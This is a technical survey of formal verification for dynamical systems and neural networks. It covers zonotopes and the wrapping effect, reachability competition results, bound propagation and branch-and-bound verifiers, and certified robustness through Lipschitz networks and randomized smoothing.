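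A zonotope keeps the link by giving each source of uncertainty its own symbol. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1, and subtracting this expression from itself gives exactly 0. For some other operations, a zonotope can give a wider range than ordinary interval arithmetic. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, square a number between 1 and 3, written as 2 + ε. The result is 4 + 4ε + ε². The standard method treats ε² as a new, unrelated quantity between −1 and 1, which gives a range from −1 to 9, while ordinary interval arithmetic gives the correct range, 1 to 9. Dividing by the square then fails in the zonotope calculation because its range contains zero. Rump and Kashiwagi's software avoids this by computing both the zonotope form and the ordinary interval, which takes more computation per operation.

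### Wrapping

Excess also arises when the chosen shape does not fit the true set. For example, a system might rotate every point in the plane by 45° around the origin at each step, starting from the box [−1, 1]², a square with half-width 1. After one step the square stands on a corner and reaches √2, about 1.41, along each axis. The smallest upright box around it has half-width √2, and the system cannot reach the corners of that box. The next step rotates the whole box, including those corners, so the new box has to be √2 times larger again.

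After k steps the half-width is (√2)ᵏ, which is 4 after four steps, about 5.66 after five and 16 after eight. By then the true set has made a full turn without ever going beyond 1.42. If the unsafe region is x ≥ 5, the tool gives a false alarm at step five. This overestimation is called the *wrapping effect*, and *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that it can grow exponentially.

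A zonotope rotates with the system. The starting box has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), which become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) after one step and return to their original values after eight. Apart from rounding, the zonotope contains no states that the system can't reach, so there is no false alarm.

Shorter time steps make the result worse here because the tool has to draw a new box more often, whereas they usually make numerical calculations more accurate. If the system makes its full turn in 16 steps of 22.5°, the half-width ends at about 72. As the steps get shorter, it approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

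The effect can also make the computed bounds useless for a system that settles down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a signal filter that computes each value as 1.8 times the previous value, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input. In simulation, the output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, the range of possible values grows from a width of 0.1 for the first uncertain value to 117 after ten steps and more than 10¹⁷⁰ after 500. Subtracting an uncertain number adds its width to the result, so the widths grow as if the minus sign in the filter were a plus.

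Revol compares several remedies. Rudolf Lohner's method chooses new coordinate axes at every step to fit the motion, and the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of variables. Another method combines several steps into one before applying interval arithmetic. This works for the filter because, with enough steps combined, the resulting step is a strong contraction even when all its negative coefficients are made positive.

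### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition where research groups run their verification tools on shared test problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for systems controlled by neural networks. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons. One tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes the verdict on a pendulum benchmark.

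The 12 benchmarks in 2026 were the same as in 2025, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools. Four of those tools returned in 2026 and solved essentially the same problems as before. The most notable change was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit for 40 seconds, and the limit falls as the distance shrinks. Simulations of the controller look stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA grows so much over time that the result is "unknown". JuliaReach also failed on the full benchmark. It proved the property only for starting velocities within ±0.14 in each direction, while the benchmark allows ±0.28.

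Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. That cannot fully explain CORA's result, because CORA's set becomes too large in position, and the limit is not used to compute the set. The benchmark also leaves little room for overestimating speed, since the limit at the nearest starting position is about 0.403 and the fastest permitted start has a speed of about 0.396. In JuliaReach's smaller starting set, no speed exceeds 0.198, so the proof leaves out the starts closest to breaking the limit.

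The task in the quadrotor benchmark is to prove that a small drone reaches a target height and stays there, with a horizon of five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to divide the starting set into 1,024 smaller sets and took about 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach returned "unknown". Since all three analysed the same controller and starting set, JuliaReach's answer reflects the precision of its analysis, not a fault in the drone. A tool's settings may also matter. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that different time steps and polynomial degrees in their own tool, Flow*, give vastly different amounts of excess.

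Dividing the starting set into pieces, as CROWN-Reach did, still proves the claim for the whole set if the pieces cover it and the tool proves the claim for each one. Division reduces the excess in the computed set because approximations to nonlinear motion are better over small sets. But the number of pieces multiplies with each variable divided. CROWN-Reach divided only four of the drone's six uncertain variables. Dividing all six into eight parts each would have produced 262,144 pieces.

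The controller can also make the proof easier or harder. In one benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle under the control of one of two networks. CORA took about two seconds to verify the network trained on whole sets of states, but 412 seconds to verify the one trained on individual states, because it had to split the starting set repeatedly. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

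On cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, CORA proved the property for a starting set with 40% of the original radius in each variable. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make this benchmark hard. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second analysis contains 500 control steps, each of which can add unreachable states to the computed set.

### When a smaller question gets the proof

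A proof for a smaller starting set is sound, but it covers fewer situations than the original question. The reduction is easy to underestimate because it applies to each variable separately. The last column of the table shows how much of the original starting set's volume remains.

| Benchmark and tool | Starting set in the benchmark | Starting set in the proof | Result listed | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
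| Docking, JuliaReach | Velocities within ±0.28 in two directions | Within ±0.14 | Unknown | 25% |
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | Six variables within ±0.4 | Within ±0.004 | Unknown | One part in 10¹² |
| Cart-pole, CORA | Position and angle within ±0.1, their rates within ±0.05 | Within ±0.04 and ±0.02 | Verified, with an asterisk | 2.6% |

Volume is only a rough guide, since the states that drop out may matter more than those that remain, as in the docking example. Covering the rest with more small proofs can also be impractical. JuliaReach took about ten seconds for its small quadrotor set. Covering the full starting set would take 10¹² sets of that size, or about 300,000 years of computing, even if every proof succeeded.

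A reader can detect the change by comparing the starting set in the proof with the one in the specification, variable by variable. The word "verified" is not enough to rule it out. In the table of results, CORA's cart-pole result has a tick and an asterisk, but the asterisk has no footnote, and the explanation appears in the text several pages later. It also helps to check that the text and the table agree. For a satellite benchmark, the table lists immrax's result as "falsified", while the text describes a successful verification.

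The time horizon needs the same check. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The car in front is still braking when the analysis ends, so the proof does not cover the rest of the emergency. If a computed set grows steadily, an analyst can get a proof by stopping before the set touches the unsafe region. In the rotation example, boxes prove safety for four steps but not for five. A horizon that ends just before the set reaches the unsafe region is suspect, particularly if the specification required a longer one.

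A finite horizon can still be the right choice. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that some failures would occur within a known time if at all, and that some models are valid only for a limited period. A finite calculation can even prove safety for unlimited time if the set computed for some later moment lies entirely inside the starting set, because the proof then already covers everything the system can do afterwards. This requires that the equations and disturbance limits stay the same and, for a controller that acts at intervals, that the later moment coincides with one of its updates.

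## Certifying a neural network over a ball of inputs

The set-based methods of reachability analysis also work on a single pass through a neural network, with layers in place of time steps. The starting set is usually a small region around one real input.

A *norm* measures the size of a change to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within a distance ε of an input x₀ under a given norm form a *norm ball*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at x₀ if it gives every input in the ball the same answer as x₀. This property is usually called *local robustness* because it concerns one input at a time.

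An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so if colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 8/255 lets every value in a picture change by up to eight steps at once. Radii in different norms are not comparable. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets a single value go from 0 to 1. If all the values change equally, though, each can change by only 0.0026, less than one step.

The main methods differ in how closely they enclose the network's output. A tiny network shows the differences:

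f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.4, for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose f is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, and the property to prove is f > 0. The two units cancel, so f is always 0.4 and the property holds. Verifiers normally treat the units as separate, so they have to derive this cancellation.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. For a linear step y = Wx + b, where x lies between l and u, the limits on y are

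W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Here W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit for f is found by setting the first unit to 0 and the second to 1, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Because this is negative, the answer is "unknown".

This is the dependency problem again, and it gets worse with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals instead of a more precise method for some hidden layers to save memory. The final bounds barely changed in a network with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds can hardly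 prove anything about a classifier's scores.

### Linear relaxation

Over a small ball, many units are always on or always off. Only undecided units, whose input can have either sign, need approximating. For limits l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the unit:

αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each undecided unit with one of its two lines, using the lower line where the unit adds to the output and the upper line where it subtracts. This produces a linear function of the original input that never exceeds the true output. The function is easy to minimize over a ball, and it preserves links between units that interval bounds discard.

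In the example the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, so

f(x) ≥ αx − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.4 = (α − 0.5)x − 0.1.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.6, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the minimum is −0.1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement also used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the search finds poor slopes, only less precise.

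Even with the best slope, the answer is still "unknown", and no other choice of lines would change that. The unit outputs 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so every convex set that encloses the unit's behaviour also contains the midpoint, an output of 0.5 at x = 0. It also contains the true output of 0 at x = 0. If the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5, then f = −0.1, a spurious counterexample that every convex relaxation of single units allows.

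Salman, Yang and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in the title of a 2019 paper. A verifier can get past it by describing several units together. In the example, adding the constraint that the two outputs are equal would be enough. The leading tools add constraints that link units, but they rely mainly on splitting the problem.

### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the example's input ball at zero proves the property. For x ≥ 0, both units output x, so f = x − x + 0.4 = 0.4. For x ≤ 0, both output 0, so f is again 0.4. These two cases cover the whole ball.

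The split works well because the linear bounds become exact once the units are decided. Interval arithmetic alone still gives a lower bound of −0.6 on [0, 1]. On a piece of width w it gives 0.4 − w, so [0, 1] would have to be cut into three pieces to make the bound positive on each.

*Branch-and-bound* repeats this on a large network. The verifier computes a bound for the whole ball. If the bound is too low, it either cuts the ball in two or picks an undecided unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. It is finished with any part where the bound proves the property, and it splits the rest again. Once every unit in a part is decided, a linear program settles that part, so the method is complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. However, the number of parts can double with every undecided unit.

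α,β-CROWN, the tool that has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021, reduces the cost per part. It includes the condition "this unit is on" in the bound itself, with an adjustable multiplier β, and so avoids solving a linear program for each part. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a graphics processor can then bound thousands of parts at the same time.

### What the tools can verify

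In that competition, VNN-COMP, each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, 1,493 by proving the property and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. The competition's tables count both as "verified".

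A year later there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 3,373 instances, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, including 1,982 proofs. Because the benchmarks changed, the higher count does not measure progress. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. A deliberately simple entry that used α-CROWN without splitting produced 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, but the gap still suggests how much branch-and-bound contributes.

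The people who propose benchmarks choose the instances, and the entrants then vote on which benchmarks belong to the regular track. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could already certify. So solving 94% of the instances does not mean that 94% of inputs are safe, or even that the tools can decide 94% of practical questions.

The scoring also tolerates some unsound answers, so a tool's place in the rankings is not evidence that its "proved" answers are backed by proofs. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers generally do not know the true answer. They reject a "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the rules for what counts as valid have changed because of rounding. One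 entrant, SobolBox, tests sample inputs and reports "unsat" (meaning proved) if the outputs it finds are far enough from a violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound. In 2025 it received credit for 1,122 such answers, while the organisers marked 55 of its results as incorrect.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances permit changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, which depends on how many units the permitted changes leave undecided. Another benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. By contrast, the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their proposers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them.

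Memory also limits certification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 GB to bound a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units. When they split the work between two processors, each used about half that. During branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the network's weights.

### Training for certifiability

Developers can make a network easier to verify through *certified training*, which computes bounds during training and penalises the network when they are too loose to prove the right answer. The network learns weights that keep the bounds tight, but it becomes somewhat less accurate.

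The usual measure of success is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a given radius. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks trained by a leading method, MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks on the network. Ladner and colleagues describe the networks' accuracy as state of the art. The test images come from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger ones in 200. Radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network.

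| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

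On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the radius lowers the normal network's standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. Even then, the network has a certified correct answer for only about one image in three.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier as well as the network, so the first two rows do not establish which network is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%, but if all the undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6% and the normal network 72.6%. Some papers, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), also report the percentage of images that withstand a strong attack. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most this percentage.

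Another approach builds a limit on sensitivity into the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a classifier whose scores have a known L in the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

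A small enough L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. In the relu example, both layers have the constant √2, so the product is 2, although f never changes. At x = 0 this certifies a radius of 0.4/2 = 0.2, while the property holds everywhere. Designers therefore train the network with every layer restricted to a constant of 1.

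*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the unquestioned state of the art on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the 35.5% in the table is probably not the best available there. The largest certified networks are also Lipschitz-based. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports networks with one to two billion, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These networks improved certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Only networks designed for this scale can reach it, so it does not help someone who has to certify an existing model.

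### Whether the ball matches real disturbances

Many ordinary disturbances fall outside small balls. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the values along it change by up to 255 steps, while typical ℓ∞ certificates allow eight or fewer. A sticker that changes 300 colour values by 0.5 each moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 8.7. Rotations and changes of scene also alter many values by large amounts. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) shows a stop sign with stickers that people easily recognise, although such changes have fooled neural networks.

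Harmful changes to an input within the ball are easy to compute but, as Brau and colleagues note, rarely occur by chance. A small certified radius therefore mainly protects against attackers, but an attacker who can put stickers on a sign has no reason to keep the changes that small.

The MetaRoom benchmark shows that certificates can fall far short of practical needs even when they concern a physical disturbance. It tests whether a robot's classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. Kaulen and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01 mm shift and a 0.00025-degree turn. A proof for shifts of up to 0.01 mm in either direction covers 0.02 mm of travel, so covering a centimetre along one axis would take 500 proofs, and covering a one-centimetre cube would take 125 million.

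Part of the difficulty comes from the encoding. The benchmark finds the range of each of the picture's 5,376 colour values during the movement, then lets every value vary independently within its range. The camera moves in only one way, but the resulting box contains a vast number of pictures that no camera position would produce, and a verifier has to prove the property for those as well.

One defense of norm balls is that a network must pass this test to be robust to realistic disturbances, since those include slight changes to pixel values. This argument is convincing when there may be an attacker, who can choose the worst pattern in the ball. It is weaker without an attacker, because random sensor noise may practically never produce that pattern.

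The stronger reply is that the same methods work for other sets of inputs. To model a sticker, one can let the pixel values in a patch range from 0 to 1 and keep the rest fixed. Each position of the patch needs a separate proof, which means 784 proofs for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture. Such wide ranges also leave many units undecided. In ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions, the five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so a box of inputs represents a range of real situations. Another benchmark uses boxes around numerical representations of sentences.

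When a disturbance has no simple formula, a second neural network can generate the disturbed pictures. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins such a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits so that verifiers can treat the two as a single network. The ball is then a set of generator settings, which control how far a digit slants, and a small change in them can alter many pixels at once. The proof covers every picture the generator produces from settings in the ball. Applying it to real handwriting requires showing that the generator can produce the slanted digits people write.

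## Certifying a smoothed classifier in place of the original

The verifiers described so far need a network's weights, and they slow down as the number of undecided units grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size or design. But its certificate covers the smoothed classifier instead of the original. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used smoothing to prove robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the theorem that most later work relies on.

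### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε changes every input value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

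R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and most certificates use this simpler formula. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it gives a radius of 0.64.

The simpler formula certifies no radius when p_A is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still certify one. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A is 0.45 and the runner-up's probability is 0.1, the radius is about 0.29.

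To see why the theorem holds, suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x′, a distance t away. The noisy copies of x and those of x′ form two overlapping clouds. We know that f assigns class A to a share p_A of the cloud around x, but not where in the cloud those copies lie. The worst case for x′ is that they lie as far from x′ as possible. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that f then has a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x to x′, with class A on the side away from the attacker's move. This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, so x′ is closer to it by t. The share of class A around x′ is therefore at least

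Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ),

which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with a radius of 0.64, a move of 0.3 lowers the guaranteed share from 90% to about 75%.

The proof assumes nothing about f. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because f might be the worst case, a classifier with a flat decision boundary. Real networks usually do not have such a boundary, so g may be robust well beyond its certified radius.

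### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A. The method for computing it has a chance of at most α, usually 0.001, of producing a bound above the true value.
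4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The second set has to be fresh because the candidate may owe its lead in the first set partly to luck.

With σ = 0.5, if 60,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 0.12. If 99,000 agree, it is about 1.1. If all of them agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, since a smaller p_A would produce such a run less than once in a thousand attempts. The radius is then about 1.9, and no input can get more with these settings. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to every possible input gets 1.9, although its true radius is infinite. Extra samples raise this ceiling only slowly:

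| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

The error probability α applies to one run on one input. If someone certifies 50,000 images with α = 0.001, an average of up to 50 certificates could be false. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. The true rate is probably lower, because a certificate is false only if the bound is too high and the answer also changes within the stated radius.

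Repeating a failed run is a more serious problem because, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, the first run has already used up the permitted error. If someone tries ten times and keeps the best result, the limit on the chance of error is about 1%, not 0.1%. Voráček's solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds, one after each new sample, that are all valid at once. The user can then stop as soon as the answer is clear, which may take ten samples, or continue past 100,000 without invalidating the result.

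### What has to run in service

The certificate for the smoothed classifier g does not cover the original network f, even at x itself. The original network could misclassify x and still classify nearly every noisy copy of x correctly, because the chance that a noisy copy is exactly x is zero. To use the certificate, a company therefore has to run g in its product.

However, no program can compute g exactly. Cohen and colleagues provide a prediction procedure that classifies noisy copies of the input, returns the most common class if its lead is statistically significant, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds, whatever the noise level.

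For any input within the certified radius, this procedure returns the certified class or abstains, except with probability α. An attacker can make it abstain often by moving the input close to the edge of the ball, where the leading class may have barely half the votes. The system therefore needs a safe way to handle abstentions, such as passing the image to a person.

If the product takes a plain majority of 100 copies and never abstains, the certificate does not apply as stated. Near the edge of the ball, such a vote can be almost a coin toss. One remedy is to claim a smaller radius, within which each copy has at least a two-thirds chance of voting for the certified class. A majority of 100 copies is then wrong less than once in a thousand votes. For σ = 0.5, this shrinks the radius by about 0.22, so the largest possible radius falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Rounding errors in the noise and the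 network leave a separate gap in the guarantee.

Some recent methods replace the sampling with a step that takes less computation, and that step must then be justified separately. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict in a single pass how often the noisy copies would agree. They use a separate set of images to measure how much its predictions tend to overestimate this, and subtract a correction before computing the radius. If the radius is positive, then with a stated probability the second network gives the same answer as g, and g keeps that answer throughout the ball.

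That probability holds only for inputs from the same source as the calibration images. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues allow a total error of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%, though they also test stricter settings. The guarantee also does not establish that the second network, which is the one that runs, gives the same answer to a manipulated picture elsewhere in the ball, the case that matters most for security.

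*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a check that covers manipulated inputs. The check uses one noisy copy of the input and approves the answer if the classifier's score is above a threshold. The paper sets the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, an attacker can change the answer and still get approval at most 5% of the time. The rate may be higher for a particular class of images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the check approves 56% of images and ordinary smoothing certifies 70%, but the check needs only 51 passes through the network per image instead of 2,000.

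### The cost in accuracy and time

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, a hundred times the largest certifiable radius. The base classifier has to recognise pictures under this noise, and a network trained only on clean pictures usually can't.

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy pictures. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. Later work puts a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues observe in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the cleaned pictures still differ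 from real ones, and they train the classifier on the worst of these differences. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four radii.

| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (Cohen and colleagues) | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | 67–76% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
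| Training on the worst differences (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Cohen and colleagues list their result for radius 2 under σ = 0.5. With 100,000 samples, smoothing at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.9, so the result presumably comes from a higher σ.

Progress since 2019 has been large, but the newest gains are uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their result of 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than their five-point lead over the 2022 method at that radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested 2,048 pictures and measured 51.6% at a radius of 0.5 for a diffusion model and a classifier that they had not fine-tuned.

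Smoothing remains competitive with networks that have built-in limits on sensitivity. At a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56% certified accuracy for a smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image network, and cite 41% for the two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass, and its certificates have no error probability.

Park and colleagues calculate that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in the standard way would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Diffusion models can make certification much slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) needed 52 minutes to certify a single picture with one earlier method. They train one network to both clean and classify the pictures, which on average cuts computation by a factor of 85 compared with diffusion-based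 methods and raises certified accuracy by 5.3%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network near the input. This approximation is a second substitution, on top of the smoothed classifier, so anyone relying on the certificate should check how it accounts for the resulting error.

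### Large inputs

An ℓ2 radius of 1.9, spread equally over all 150,528 values of a picture, lets each value change by 1.9/√150,528, or about 1.25/255, which is little more than one step on the 0–255 scale. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows almost nine steps. For a colour picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, it allows about a quarter of a step, so it does not cover a one-step change to every value.

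In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a stricter limit, in which the ℓ2 radius itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input values d grows. This shrinkage depends on the noise level σ, which their illustration reduces at the same rate. If σ stays fixed, their upper bound for Gaussian noise stays close to 5σ for any input size.

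The guarantee therefore depends on how much noise the classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that a classifier can tolerate more noise in higher-resolution images, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's width and height lets the classifier tolerate about twice the σ. The ℓ2 radius then doubles, but so does √d, so the guarantee per value stays the same. Averaging does not help with data in which every value carries separate information.

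Xia and colleagues use the same redundancy differently. They split each picture into two smaller ones, each containing half the pixels of every 2 × 2 block, and smooth the two separately. An attacker has to divide the permitted change between them. If the halves have certified radii R₁ and R₂, the whole picture has certified radius (R₁ + R₂)/√2. When R₁ and R₂ are equal, this is 41% larger than the radius of either half, so the user can get the same radius with less noise.

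With a diffusion model, the split raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet. Other gains were negligible. For a classifier trained on noisy ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 38.0% to 38.4%, or two pictures out of 500. The method also has to run a classifier on both halves. When the halves are equal, its upper bound still falls in proportion to 1/√d, so the method eases the limit by a constant factor but does not remove it.

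### Whether a certified answer is a correct one

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people misread certificates of every kind, including those from smoothing. They point out that the radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, although papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to fool the classifier. The certificate doesn't show that the current answer is correct or that the input hasn't been manipulated.

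One example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, with an estimated probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, each input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, and these certificates are all true but useless.

The same can happen with a good classifier. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog by a distance of 3, and the smoothed classifier labels the result "cat" with a certified radius of 1. The certificate is valid, since every picture within 1 of the altered one is also labeled "cat". But it does not cover the original picture, which is 3 away.

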